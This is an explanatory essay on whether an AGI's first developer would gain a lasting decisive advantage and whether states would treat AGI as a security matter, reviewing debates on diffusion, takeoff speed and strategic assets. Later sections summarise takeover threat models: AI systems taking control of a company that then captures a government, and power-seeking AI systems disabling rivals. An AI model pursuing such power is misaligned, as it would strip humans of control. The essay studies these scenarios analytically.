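# Whether the first developer of AGI would gain a decisive advantage: diffusion, gradual rollout and international security

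## The question and the terms it is argued in

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most economically valuable cognitive work at least as well as people. Companies in the United States, China and elsewhere are trying to build it, and researchers disagree about what would follow if one company succeeded well before the others. Some expect that company, or the state behind it, to gain an advantage that nobody could undo, and they think governments will have to treat such a system as a matter of national security. Others expect competitors to catch up and the benefits to spread gradually through the economy, and they see security as one concern among many.

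Suppose a company has a system that can do most office work, research and programming. Its nearest rival is six months behind, meaning it needs six months to reach the leader's current level. During those months the leader can sell the system's labour, put thousands of copies to work on its own research, or offer its government first use. The dispute is about whether the lead gives the company or its country power over others, whether it lasts, and whether governments will treat the system as a security matter by restricting it, guarding it or taking it over.

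These three questions can have different answers, though people tend to answer them together. If the system is very good at breaking into the software that runs power grids, a government may well restrict access to it as soon as officials hear of it, even if a foreign system will have the same ability within months. The government would then have made the system a security matter without gaining a lasting advantage. A reader commenting under the essay *An AI Manhattan Project Is Not Inevitable* describes a similar outcome, in which officials take down the first provider, everyone has the technology a year later, and the government has not made enough use of its one-year lead.

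A company might also stay six months ahead for a decade and earn large profits from customers who want the newest version, yet have little power over anyone because everyone else can get by with an older model. A short lead can still matter enormously if its holder uses it to do something that others cannot reverse. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, describes such a lead in *The Project*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness* (2024), where he writes that being mere months ahead could decide a military conflict.

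### What counts as AGI

Some definitions of AGI are stricter than others. OpenAI's charter, quoted in *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) defines it more strictly, as a system that equals or surpasses people on all or almost all cognitive tasks. The company in the example could plausibly claim to have AGI under OpenAI's definition but fall short of the Safety Report's.

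The choice of definition affects forecasts. Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025) each used their own definition in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a collection of papers for the research organisation RAND and the University of Pennsylvania. Miles Brundage, who doubts that the term is very useful, predicted that by the end of 2027 computers would do almost every valuable computer-based task better and more cheaply than people. Sarah Kreps, who took AGI to mean a system that reasons, learns and plans by itself across many domains, put full AGI 15 to 30 years away. They also disagree about the pace of progress.

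Many of the boldest claims concern superintelligence, which *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) defines as AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. An argument about superintelligence applies to the company in the example only if its system will lead to a superintelligent one before the rival's does. The separate dispute about "takeoff" concerns how quickly that step would come.

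A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models in existence at a given time. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and they largely determine its output. A frontier model can also be open-weight. If the rival in the example published its model's weights on finishing, anyone with enough computing power could have the leader's ability six months after the leader did.

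### General-purpose technology and diffusion

Much of the argument depends on whether AGI would behave like a general-purpose technology, economists' term for technologies such as electricity and the steam engine. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, identified three features of such a technology in an interview with The Wire China: it has room for continual improvement, it has a wide variety of uses, and its full effect arrives only when other technologies change to accommodate it. Some early uses of electricity were in lighting, but the biggest productivity gains came much later, when manufacturers electrified their factories. Ding sees early signs that AI is a general-purpose technology. For example, AI looks more general than biotechnology or blockchain on measures of how wide a range of other fields cite a technology's patents. He adds that it is hard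 to identify a general-purpose technology before it has had a large effect.

Ding also breaks technological change into invention (the first breakthrough), innovation (the first practical application) and diffusion (the spread of that application among users). Narayanan applies the scheme to AI in *AI as Normal Technology*, a project with Sayash Kapoor. Large language models are a method, and an AI code editor is a product built on it. Individuals then start making simple apps with the product, and deeper adaptation comes later. Narayanan points to a big gap between models and products, so a model's high score does not show whether the product is useful.

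In debates about AGI, diffusion also means the spread of a capability to competitors, which is distinct from its spread among users. Spread to competitors shrinks the lead, whereas banks, hospitals and ministries in the leader's own country must learn to use the system before the lead raises output. If offices need two years to reorganise around the system, a rival six months behind will have a comparable one long before the leader's customers have finished, and the country that adopts faster may do better than the country that was first.

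A capability can reach competitors and users by at least seven routes:

- Sale: the developer charges for access, and customers use the ability without ever holding the model.
- Publication: researchers describe a method in a paper, and other teams rebuild it.
- Open weights: the developer posts the model itself for download and cannot take it back.
- Distillation: a competitor trains a "student" model to imitate the outputs of a stronger "teacher".
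- Theft: spies or criminals copy the weights or the secret methods behind them.
- Staff moves: an engineer changes employer and brings along what he or she knows.
- Rediscovery: another team finds the same method by itself, perhaps encouraged by the news that it can be done.

These routes deliver different things. A customer can use a system for as long as the seller allows it. A thief who takes the weights gets the system itself, which Aschenbrenner calls "literally a copy of superintelligence", but not necessarily the skill to build the next one. Papers and departing engineers transfer that skill, but not a finished model. Whoever receives the capability also needs computing power to run it, which Brundage expects to be the main limit on states that come close behind the United States. The leader can stop selling and publishing and spend money on guards and vetting, but it cannot forbid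 researchers abroad from making the same discoveries.

### Whose advantage, and of what kind

The most demanding term in the debate is "decisive strategic advantage", which the philosopher Nick Bostrom defines in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* as a lead in technology and other means large enough to permit complete world domination. The lead required depends on the period. The EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* points out that a technology that would have let its owner rule the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today.

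A decisive strategic advantage requires more than being much stronger than everyone else. Mateusz, writing for the research group Convergence Analysis, points out that the United States was far more powerful than its opponents in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq and still failed to get its way. His most extreme example is North Sentinel, an island in the Bay of Bengal whose few inhabitants have Stone Age technology and have driven off every attempt at contact. Mateusz concedes that the comparison is loose, since industrial countries have little to gain on the island. More usefully, the essay separates the claim that some possible AI might give a superpower a decisive strategic advantage from the further claim that the United States can build such an AI in present circumstances, and soon enough to justify the investment. Mateusz doubts the further claim.

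In economics, a company or country that develops a technology first has a first-mover advantage, which is a temporary head start. Sytsma describes how this could become a "decisive economic advantage" with AI. Better AI leads to wider use and higher income, which pay for still better AI, and the gap widens until no policy available to the follower can restore the balance in time to matter. Sytsma notes that the term refers to a capacity for dominance and doesn't imply an intent to use it.

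A country can gain an economic advantage without a military one, or the reverse. It might grow many times richer than its neighbour and still be unable to coerce it, especially if the neighbour has nuclear weapons. A secret ability to disable another country's air defences would help greatly in a war but would hardly show in the national accounts. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, covers both kinds of advantage in the essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, which Mateusz quotes. In his account, democracies would hold "robust military superiority" and share the benefits of AI with countries that support their coalition.

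It also matters whether a company or a country holds the advantage. If a company's closest rival is a domestic firm six months behind, the company has a six-month lead, while its country has whatever lead the two firms share over foreign developers. A company also has no army, courts or power to tax, and it operates on the territory of a state that has all three. Its lead becomes the state's only through some arrangement between them. Aschenbrenner mentions nationalisation, contracts like those of Boeing and Lockheed Martin with the US Defense Department, and a joint venture of AI developers, cloud providers and government. He wants the state in charge partly because he finds it plausible that the head of a private company with superintelligence could stage a coup. *An AI Manhattan Project Is Not Inevitable* gives the state the more modest role of a customer, buying AI as it buys steel and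 computers.

### What "inevitably" could mean

Claims about AGI often include the word "inevitable", which people use in at least three senses. It can mean that something will happen whatever the circumstances. It can mean that something will happen by default, though luck or a technical surprise might lead to a different outcome. Or it can mean that something will happen unless people act to prevent it, which they still can.

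Aschenbrenner writes that a government AGI project is inevitable, though not inevitably good, and he presents this as a description rather than a recommendation. Taken literally, this means the project will happen in every case. But he also says that a lot depends on how a consensus forms and which frightening demonstrations come first, which sounds more like a claim about the default. Brundage uses the third sense in his forecast for 2027, which holds "absent significant efforts to prevent this outcome". *Keep the Future Human* (2023), which calls for hard global limits on AI's general capability, rejects talk of inevitability altogether as "a choice masquerading as fate".

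The senses require different evidence. Electricity refutes the claim that states always take over technologies their armies depend on, because every modern army depends on it and no government ran a Manhattan Project for it. It is much weaker evidence against the claim that states do so by default. Testing that claim requires knowing how often states have stepped in and whether AGI resembles the cases where they did. The claim that states will step in unless someone prevents it requires evidence about who could prevent it, and how.

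Believing that a race is inevitable can also help cause one. A US congressional commission recommended a Manhattan Project-style programme to reach AGI first, and Mateusz warns that following this advice could set off the race with China that the commission said it was responding to.

### The two positions

Some people argue that AGI differs from every earlier technology because it can do the work of inventing. Whoever has it first can set an enormous number of copies to improving AI, which turns a six-month lead into a much larger lead in ability. The same copies can design weapons, break into networks and run businesses. In a summary posted by the Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2024), Aschenbrenner says superintelligence will give "a decisive economic and military advantage". People who hold this view say the state will take control once officials understand this, though it may act late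 and badly. They argue that officials cannot leave the system with a start-up, because foreign spies would steal it and an unelected chief executive would command the most powerful weapon in the world.

Others expect AGI to follow the path of earlier general-purpose technologies. They argue that early leads erode as rivals invest, imitate and shift resources, and that the main uncertainty is how long this takes. In their view, a model is an input, like electricity, that achieves little until thousands of firms and agencies have combined it with their own data, tools and staff. Ding argues that a country's ability to do this across its whole economy matters more than being first. Armed forces can also buy the models that everyone else buys and keep secret only the last few steps that turn a general ability into a weapon. *An AI Manhattan Project Is Not Inevitable* argues that they already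 do this with most military technology. Governments would then be interested and important customers without having to own the industry.

Some people hold parts of both positions. Brundage thinks other states will by default stay close behind the United States, because the leading companies are far from able to prevent theft by a determined foreign government. He also calls AI "definitionally dual use", equally fit for civilian and military purposes, and expects the speed and confusion of the competition to make international crises likely.

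## Arguments over whether a technological lead lasts

Nick Bostrom's case that one AI project could pull away from all the others depends on how long takeoff lasts and how far the leading project is ahead of the next one. Katja Grace (2014) summarises the argument in *Superintelligence 7*, written for an online reading group. In Bostrom's historical examples, leaders were a few months to a few years ahead of their closest followers. A project with a six-month lead would finish a week-long takeoff before the follower started, but if takeoff lasted twenty years, the follower and many others would start almost as soon as the leader did.

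Bostrom thinks the leading project could gain a decisive advantage even if a second project begins its takeoff before the leader's ends. Progress may speed up during a takeoff, so a project that starts slightly later could still be far behind when the leader reaches superintelligence. For example, if the leader makes most of its progress in the final month, a project following the same path one month behind would still have most of that progress to make.

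Bostrom also expects AI to leak less than human organisations do. *Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition* (Wu, 2022), a student dissertation that argues against Bostrom, reports two of his reasons. An AI system avoids the loyalty problems of a human organisation, and a rival that watches the leader closely still needs time to switch to the leader's approach. One reader of Grace's summary doubts that switching takes long, since a rival with the leader's code could run it. Another reader answers that the rival may need a while to conclude that its own approach is losing, and that the code may suit different hardware from the rival's.

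Grace notes that few people accept Bostrom's conclusion, often because they reject his argument earlier in the book that one project could plausibly outgrow the rest of the world in less than a month. Grace adds that even an AI more capable than all of humanity would not let anyone dominate if different organisations controlled its copies, as eventually happens with most technologies.

### One project or a whole economy

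The economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky had already argued about such sudden growth in a series of blog posts in 2008, later collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). Hanson thought growth would involve the whole economy. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* compares Hanson's view to how mechanical gears led to the steam engine and the steam engine to the railway, with various people contributing over decades. Yudkowsky thought growth could be local, with a single AI improving itself until it outclassed everyone else.

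Hanson imagines a venture capitalist reading the business plan of UberTool, a company with a set of tools that are good for improving one another. The company may sell a few minor patents, but it keeps its main improvements to itself and uses them to make its own toolmakers more productive. Once its costs have fallen far enough, it plans to expand suddenly and dominate most industries. Hanson asks what would persuade an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of working.

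The closest real case Robin Hanson knows to a project that pulls ahead by improving its own tools is Douglas Engelbart's. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to build a rapidly improving set of tools, and in 1968 his team showed the public a mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. The team had a huge head start on the most powerful invention of the century, yet it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. Hanson doubts that a few more key insights would have helped, because most tools also need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

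Yudkowsky replies that self-improving AI would differ from everything before it. Natural selection produced the human brain, but brains did almost nothing to change how natural selection works. People invented writing and science, which helped them invent more, but their brains stayed the same. An AI that understood its own code could improve its own ability to make improvements, so each round would make the next more effective. Yudkowsky concludes that past economic growth is a poor guide to how fast such an AI would grow, and that the AI would not need to cooperate with a large society of equals.

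Hanson calls Yudkowsky's theory that changes to the inventing process itself matter most untested, and checks it against the historical record. If the theory were right, the arrival of human culture should have raised growth far more than farming or industry did, but he estimates that all three raised it by similar amounts. He also points out that Yudkowsky had so far drawn no conclusion about inequality between winners and losers. This matters to whether a lead lasts because many projects could share even very fast growth. Hanson thinks the gains from farming and industry were spread more evenly than those from earlier transitions mainly because information had begun to leak more easily.

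Engelbart's failure is weaker evidence than it looks, because his tools only assisted human researchers, whereas AGI would do the research itself. But Hanson's explanation of the failure still applies. If progress takes thousands of small insights, a company with AGI can keep its lead only by finding them on its own faster than the rest of the world finds and shares them.

Muehlhauser (2016), in *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em*, reproduces a later version of Hanson's case, with fifteen reasons to doubt a local intelligence explosion. For example, Hanson writes that in 60 years of AI research, a system's high-level design had made only a modest difference to its performance, and that most research progress does not come from a few geniuses. Muehlhauser agreed with a reader who complained that the works Hanson cites support weaker claims than the ones Hanson makes.

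### The case for a gradual takeoff

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, makes a simpler argument in a guest contribution to Grace's summary. A small group with better technology will usually do research more slowly than the rest of the world combined. It will also usually sell or lease its technology, because a technology is worth more when more people use it. Christiano estimates that a team with a billion-dollar budget would have to become about 10,000 times more productive to outcompete the world, which he considers conceivable but unlikely. Grace makes a similar point about selling, arguing that a lone inventor of writing probably should not have hoarded it in the hope of seizing power.

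A commenter objected that a project doesn't need to outproduce the world if it can overpower the world's armies or steal what others make. Christiano answered that AI looks better suited to production than to war. He thought governments were much more likely to confiscate the assets of an economically dominant firm than the firm was to steal the world's resources and get away with it.

In 2018 Christiano published a fuller case for gradual takeoff, which Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) later discussed. He argues that before anyone has an incredibly intelligent AI, someone will probably have a slightly worse one, which would bring almost as much economic growth and military capability. The world would therefore change radically before the more intelligent one arrived. To make this testable, he predicts that world output will double over some four-year period before it first doubles within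 one year. Doubling in four years means growth of about 19% a year, compared with the 3% he takes as normal.

If he is right, the company that finishes the strongest system will face rivals who could resist it, because they will already have been using nearly equal systems for some time in their laboratories, factories and armed forces.

Yudkowsky accepts that there will be precursors but denies that they will have a proportionate effect. He notes that the Wright brothers built prototypes before the Flyer, but that these did not fly at a fifth of its speed. By his estimate, chimpanzees have at least 95% of the human brain's machinery, yet they have far less than 10% of the human effect on the world. Christiano had already answered the chimpanzee comparison by arguing that evolution did not select chimpanzees for usefulness, whereas AI developers will work directly on usefulness and so should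 make steadier progress. Yudkowsky calls this an argument from ignorance, because a difference between evolution and engineering does not show that progress in engineering will be steady. He also expects regulation to keep early AI from transforming the economy, so economic output might grow as normal until a far stronger system appeared.

Even if Christiano is right about the pace, rivals will be able to resist only if they own some of the slightly worse systems. World output could climb steadily while one company owned each year's best system.

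### A gradual takeoff with one winner

The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, grants Christiano the gradual takeoff. He takes up Christiano's remark that the future will be like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster, and argues that one project could still gain the ability to take over the world. The argument has five steps:

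1. Several times in the past 300 years, one country could have conquered the entire world as it had been 30 years earlier. Kokotajlo's evidence is mostly naval, aerial and colonial.
2. A 30-year lead was therefore enough for domination in the industrial era.
3. If progress runs 10 times faster, 3 years should bring the same advantage. If it runs 100 times faster, 0.3 years should, which is less than four months.
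4. Leads of 0.3 to 3 years are fairly common in technology, so an AI project could well have one.
5. The project has a reasonable chance of keeping that lead for the few years that takeoff lasts.

Kokotajlo put the chance that some project would gain this ability at 30% or more. He did not predict that the project would use it.

A common objection is that a project could get far enough ahead to gain a decisive advantage only by innovating faster than the rest of the world combined. A toy model shows how a project could lead without doing so. In the model, each project makes discoveries and either publishes or hoards them. Suppose the world has published 90 ideas, the leader has hoarded 10 more and the runner-up has hoarded 8. The leader can use 100 ideas, the runner-up 98 and everyone else 90. The leader is ahead even though it found only a small part of the total. With more ideas to work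 from, it also makes discoveries slightly faster, so the gap grows.

A leading project can keep its advances to itself only if it has enough money. Kokotajlo pointed out that DeepMind was then losing about a billion dollars a year and that its parent company kept funding it. He thought investors or a government could support a secretive project for about five years. The other projects might unite against the leader, but he expected them to find sharing AI research harder than running a trade embargo, because the research depends more on a few talented people talking face to face. A coalition that did succeed would in effect be one large project, and could gain a decisive advantage itself.

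His illustrative scenario contains an arithmetic error. The leader starts a year ahead, and leaks cut this to six months, which he equates with 15 to 150 years of the Industrial Revolution. At 10 to 100 times the speed of the Industrial Revolution, six months are equivalent to 5 to 50 years. If the speed is only 10 times as fast, the leader's 5-year advantage falls well short of the 30 years supposedly needed for domination.

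### The flaw in the fifth step

By early 2021 Kokotajlo had found a much bigger mistake, which he explains in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (DSA stands for decisive strategic advantage). He had mixed up two ways of measuring a lead: the number of ideas the leader has and the follower lacks, and the clock time the follower needs to reach the leader's present position.

Suppose a project normally gains 10 ideas a year and the leader has hoarded 30. The follower needs three years to catch up, so the leader has a three-year lead. If domination takes a 30-year lead, it takes 300 ideas. If progress then speeds up tenfold, to 100 ideas a year, the lead needed for domination falls to three years, as Kokotajlo said. But the leader's own lead also falls, from three years to 0.3, because the follower can now find 30 ideas in that time, so the leader still has only 30 of the 300 ideas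 it needs.

| Ideas gained per year | What 30 hoarded ideas are worth | Lead needed for domination (300 ideas) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 years | 30 years |
| 100 | 0.3 years | 3 years |
| 1,000 | 11 days | 0.3 years |

In every row, the leader's lead is a tenth as long as domination requires. The faster pace shortens both the required lead and the actual lead by the same factor. To keep a three-year lead, the leader would have to hoard ten times as many ideas as before. Kokotajlo concludes that this is almost as hard as stretching a three-year lead to 30 years would have been in the twentieth century.

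He now thinks the corrected argument points to nearly the opposite conclusion. The more widely takeoff is distributed among projects, the more strongly this effect works against any one of them dominating. He still accepts the other steps.

### What could rescue the argument

The lead survives if the leader makes all of its progress itself. Kokotajlo compares two projects that keep all their ideas to themselves to two identical cars accelerating onto a motorway, one three seconds behind the other. The distance between them grows as they speed up, but the second car stays three seconds behind. Public research acts like a strong wind that pushes both cars equally. If 90% of the leader's new ideas come from public research, its lead in ideas grows slightly while its lead in time shrinks sharply.

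In his model, each project makes discoveries in proportion to the ideas it can already use. Suppose the leader finds a share *s* of its new ideas in-house, and the rival is identical except that it started later. When progress becomes *k* times faster, the gap in ideas is multiplied by *k* to the power *s*, and the clock-time lead by *k* to the power *s* − 1.

A leader with 30 hoarded ideas and a tenfold speed-up ends up with 300 if it finds all its new ideas in-house, and can then dominate. If it finds 10% in-house, it ends up with about 38, and its three-year lead shrinks to about four and a half months. With a hundredfold speed-up, a leader that finds half of its new ideas in-house also reaches 300.

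Kokotajlo guesses that it would probably be enough for one company to do 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years. In the calculation above, a company with a constant 30% share gets to only 60 ideas after a tenfold speed-up and about 120 after a hundredfold one. His guess therefore depends on a further assumption, such as that the company's share grows during takeoff, or that the leader is much larger than its closest rival as well as earlier.

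The argument could also hold if leaks don't speed up along with research. Suppose the leader finds 10 ideas a year and 9 of them leak, so its stock of secret ideas grows by one a year. If research becomes ten times faster while spies and disloyal employees work at their old pace, the leader finds 100 ideas a year and still loses 9. Starting from 30 secret ideas, it would have 300 after about three years.

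Kokotajlo argued in 2019 that leaks would behave roughly like this, because the same kinds of people would still work in the same kinds of companies and governments. He was not very confident, since AI might make spying easier or harder. When a reader raised the point again under the *Review*, he agreed that slow leaks probably make domination more likely than it was during earlier accelerations, but he was unsure whether they would offset the automatic shrinking of the lead.

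The example favors the leader because it assumes that ideas leak one at a time. A single theft of the model's weights would give the thief a model built with all of the leader's secret ideas. Rival researchers will also rediscover those ideas themselves, and faster if AI is speeding up their work too.

### Counting the lead in ideas

Another reader of the *Review* asked whether the ability to dominate should depend on the lead in ideas rather than in years. Kokotajlo replied that it might, and called his model "a bit janky". He had assumed that power comes from a lead measured in clock time, and then added that the necessary lead shrinks as progress speeds up.

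If the reader is right, the range of 0.3 to 3 years is only the time that 300 ideas would take at the new pace. Companies today often lead by a year or two, but that does not bring any of them closer to a lead of 300 ideas. The original argument seemed strong because it compared leads at today's pace with the shorter time needed at a faster pace.

However, if ideas are the measure, a leader can also gain power while its lead in years shrinks. The leader that found half of its ideas in-house began three years ahead. After the hundredfold speed-up, it was only 0.3 years ahead, but it had 300 ideas instead of 30. Measuring only the months between two companies' models would have suggested that the follower was catching up.

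Domination may not take a fixed number of ideas, and ideas may not be similar enough to count. Kokotajlo says the revised model would gain support if the years needed for domination had fallen in step with the rise in ideas produced per year, but he has no such data. A commenter suggests distinguishing a broad advantage across many abilities from an overwhelming advantage in a single important one. Kaj Sotala's essay *Decisive Strategic Advantage without a Hard Takeoff (part 1)* argues that a small edge in one crucial offensive ability might be enough, especially where attack is easier than defence. The attacker would also need to be able to rebuild afterwards, since an AI that destroyed the economy supplying its electricity would gain little.

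How long a lead has to last depends on how quickly its holder can use it. The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein model this for AI systems that seek power for themselves. In their model, the first system disables the second if it can prepare an attack in less time than the second's lag plus the time the second needs to prepare a defence. If the second system is 15 days behind and needs 3 days to prepare its defence, an attack that takes 30 days to prepare comes too late. If the second system is 60 days behind and the attack takes 6 days to prepare, the first system almost certainly wins.

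The length of takeoff makes no difference in this model, because Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein assume it is the same for both systems, so it cancels out. Speeding up research and the preparation of attacks and defences by the same factor does not change the outcome either. But if an attack requires factories or weapons that still take as long to build, faster research shrinks the lag without shortening the attack time, and the leader may lose an opportunity it would have had in a slower world.

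### A company against a state

Christiano and Kokotajlo turned out to agree that a country could gain a decisive advantage. The *Review* quotes Christiano as saying that a major world power could plausibly pull ahead technologically and eventually "win a war handily", and that this would take less and less time as progress accelerated. His doubts are about smaller entities such as companies.

The historical part of Kokotajlo's argument also applies better to countries than to companies. The 30-year figure is based on great powers, which already had large populations, industries and armed forces before they gained any technological lead. A company starts with a tiny share of the world's resources, so the same technological lead would leave it much further from domination.

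Kokotajlo replies that small entities often gain control of large ones. He imagines a company taking over the US government through lobbying and activism enhanced by technology, and perhaps "some skullduggery", rather than by fighting a war against it. He usually also assumes that AI systems the company built or bought have already taken control of the company.

This addresses Christiano's point about size, because a company can influence officials without outproducing the country they govern. But Kokotajlo does not explain how the takeover would work or how large an advantage in persuasion it would require. The state can also act first. Bostrom expects governments that see an intelligence explosion coming to monitor AI projects or take them over, which he thinks would be easier with very large projects than with small secret ones. A company that did 30% of the world's strategically relevant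 research would be hard to overlook.

Capturing a government would give the company the state powers it lacks. But it would still have only its country's lead over other countries, and foreign developers could keep narrowing that lead.

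## Arguments over whether general capability must become a security matter

A government might take control of the leading company's system even if the company never pulls far ahead of its rivals. Leopold Aschenbrenner calls superintelligence "a matter of national security" in *Situational Awareness*, and predicted in 2024 that the US government would have some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028. Hendrycks and colleagues call it "inescapably a matter of national security" and argue that neither voluntary pauses by industry nor attempts to keep governments out can change that. The reasoning rests on roughly four premises:

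1. A system that is good at most cognitive work is good at some military work.
2. Nobody can cleanly remove the harmful part and leave the useful part intact.
3. States will notice.
4. States do not leave such power in private hands.

The first three premises show only that governments will care about the system. The fourth is needed to conclude that they will make it a government project, and Hendrycks and colleagues do not rely on it much. They describe several "AI Manhattan Projects" that large corporations already finance. They want states to restrict chips, protect model weights from theft and deter rivals' most dangerous projects by threatening sabotage, none of which requires a state to own a developer.

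### General ability and military use

The first premise is hard to deny, because armed forces write software, manage supplies and interpret intelligence, and AGI could by definition do most such work. *AI and International Security*, an OpenAI paper (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), suggests that general models may change security more than specialised ones built for tasks such as image recognition. It also notes that models have tended to improve at mathematics, coding and writing at the same time. If this continues, a developer trying to build a better office assistant will also produce a better military planner.

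A small gain in general ability could bring a sudden military gain. Pruet and colleagues give the example of plans that contain a trap, a move that looks good at first and goes wrong only several decisions later. If it goes wrong at the fifth decision, a planner who can reliably think only four decisions ahead will walk into a trap that one who can think five ahead would avoid. The side that can think further ahead can then set traps that the other side cannot see.

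But the first premise is equally true of electricity and computers, and both stayed mostly civilian. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that comparing AI to electricity understates the danger. They prefer to compare it to nuclear, chemical and biological technology, which can strengthen a country but also cause mass destruction.

Their objection concerns how much harm AI could do, not how general it is. A sufficiently capable AI system might help someone design a pathogen, which a power station cannot do. To distinguish AGI from electricity, the first premise therefore has to be that the system will be good at unusually dangerous or decisive military work. That may well be true, but it requires evidence about particular abilities and does not follow from generality alone.

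### When a technology needs the state's attention

Ding and Dafoe (2020), in *The Logic of Strategic Assets*, ask when leaders should treat a good or technology as "strategic", meaning that it needs attention from the highest levels of the state. Military usefulness is not enough. Infantry platoons depend on the M240 machine gun, but most countries can easily make or buy such guns, so presidents need not worry about the supply. Ding and Dafoe propose a formula:

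Strategic level = importance × externality × nationalization

Importance is the asset's economic or military value. An externality is a cost or benefit to the country that companies and individual armed services ignore when making decisions. "Nationalization" here means the extent to which the externality affects one country and not its rivals; it does not refer to state ownership.

Because the three factors multiply, an asset that scores zero on any of them is not strategic. Basic medical research is important and companies invest too little in it, but it scores low on the third factor because the findings soon reach rival countries as well. Even nuclear weapons may score low on the second factor, since states already manage them directly and little is neglected.

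Ding and Dafoe describe three kinds of externality, and they find all three in AI:

| Kind | Why private decisions fall short | Earlier example | Example in AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cumulative | Entry is so costly that companies invest too little, and latecomers stay behind | Aircraft engines since 1945 | Platforms whose users supply data that improves the product and attracts more users |
| Infrastructure | Benefits spread through the economy, and the inventor cannot charge for them all | US railways, 1850–1890 | AI as a general-purpose technology |
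| Dependency | Buyers ignore the national risk of relying on a few suppliers | Nitrates for German explosives in the First World War | Chips and the machines that make them |

They consider infrastructure the most important of the three for AI. The usual remedy for that kind of neglect is long-term public investment and reform of the organisations that use the technology, while restricting access to the best model would make it worse.

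By these criteria, electricity is a weaker counterexample than it first appears. Ding and Dafoe list it as strategic from about 1890 to 1920, so it did deserve high-level attention for a generation, but that attention left plenty of room for private companies. They expect armies to struggle to keep a lead in image recognition or supply planning, which build directly on open civilian research, but think a lead may last longer in complex weapons with built-in AI.

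For a company with a six-month lead, the formula's result depends on how long the lead lasts. The company will pay to protect its weights up to the value of the business it would lose if spies stole them. Its country would also lose its lead over foreign rivals, but the company has little reason to pay to prevent that. The country's loss is therefore an important externality, and its rivals would gain from it. Once foreign developers have an equally good system, however, there is no lead left to protect, and this reason for calling the company's system strategic no longer applies.

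The formula also gives a low score on the third factor to a model that helps terrorists make a pathogen, because such a model threatens every country. Ding and Dafoe designed their criteria for competition between states, so a government could find that AGI is not a strategic asset in their sense and still have good reason to restrict it.

Some people want states to intervene even though they expect no country to win. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) describes three views. Under the "dominance" doctrine, the first developer overpowers everyone else. Under the "extinction" doctrine, people lose control of superintelligence altogether, so anyone who holds this view has a security reason to stop every developer, including those at home. Under the "replacement" doctrine, AI takes over much human work without overturning the balance of power.

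### Whether the dangerous part can be separated

Experiments can show how well developers remove a particular skill, such as hacking, from a model. A conceptual argument also supports the second premise, which is that some dangerous abilities are uses of a harmless one. British signals intelligence discovered public-key cryptography and kept it secret for years before other researchers published the idea. Pruet and colleagues point out that a good enough AI could work out such secrets without stealing anything. A developer could hardly remove that ability without also making the model worse at mathematics.

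Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe apply a similar point to arms control in the collection by Kreps and colleagues. Nuclear technology has a narrow range of uses and needs facilities that outsiders can observe, but civilian and military AI are often functionally identical and used by the same organisations. Inspectors checking a rival's compliance with an agreement on military AI would therefore need access to its commercial secrets as well as its military ones. For these reasons, they say AI is in a "dead zone" for arms control.

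One proposal is to make military systems deliberately distinguishable. A "cartel" of leading states and companies would agree on standards such as verifiable watermarks, separate hardware or particular safety protocols. Companies would have commercial reasons to join, because governments might pay more for compliant systems and shut other suppliers out of valuable markets.

Such standards could help states that want to show restraint. They would do less to stop a state that wanted to cheat, since its army could plan an invasion using an ordinary commercial model with no military mark. The cartel would need some way to detect this, which brings back the problem of inspection.

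If Vaynman and Volpe are right that civilian and military AI are so hard to tell apart, this supports the second premise but makes the fourth less plausible. Restricting enriched uranium does little harm to a country's civilian economy, but restricting a model that is good at both accounting and war planning also stops businesses from using it for accounting. The more closely civilian and military uses are connected, the more civilian benefits a country loses by treating the whole system as a weapon.

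Ding and Dafoe describe a similar drawback in the market for chip-making equipment, where US companies had about half of global sales. Export controls let the United States exploit China's dependence on this equipment. But they also reduce US companies' revenue, and European and Japanese competitors can take the sales and build up their own advantages.

### Capability and power

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor dispute the idea that a more capable system automatically brings more power. They call AI "normal" in the sense that electricity and the internet are normal, and they expect it to transform the economy over decades. In a passage that Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes, they replace the "slippery" concept of intelligence with capability, which is what a system can do, and power, which is its ability to change the world around it. That power depends largely on the access and authority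 that people give the system.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue again in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that benefits and risks arise when people deploy AI, so governments and companies have many chances to shape the outcome after a developer finishes a model. They do not think self-improvement would lead to superintelligence, because many limits on an AI system's power lie outside the system. An AI could improve its own design without gaining legal authority or reforming a ministry. They point to air traffic control, which still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology even though the drawbacks of the delay are obvious.

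Greater capability can lead companies to use an AI system less. *The Security Cost of Intelligence* (2026) models companies that give more capable systems more authority over their operations. If a company's controls do not keep up, the cost of securing the system rises faster than the productivity gain, and the company is better off using the stronger system less widely. Companies can avoid this by limiting a system's authority regardless of how capable it is.

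Armed forces also have difficulty absorbing new technology. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary whom Pruet and colleagues interviewed, compares a military that cannot absorb AI to a person at a feast whose jaw is wired shut. Ding and Dafoe cite Germany, which had more advanced radar than Britain before the Second World War, but whose navy did not share the work with its air force. When British bombers attacked two days after Britain declared war, German radar detected them, but no fighters took off to intercept them. Britain got more out of its less advanced radar by connecting it to a working air defence system.

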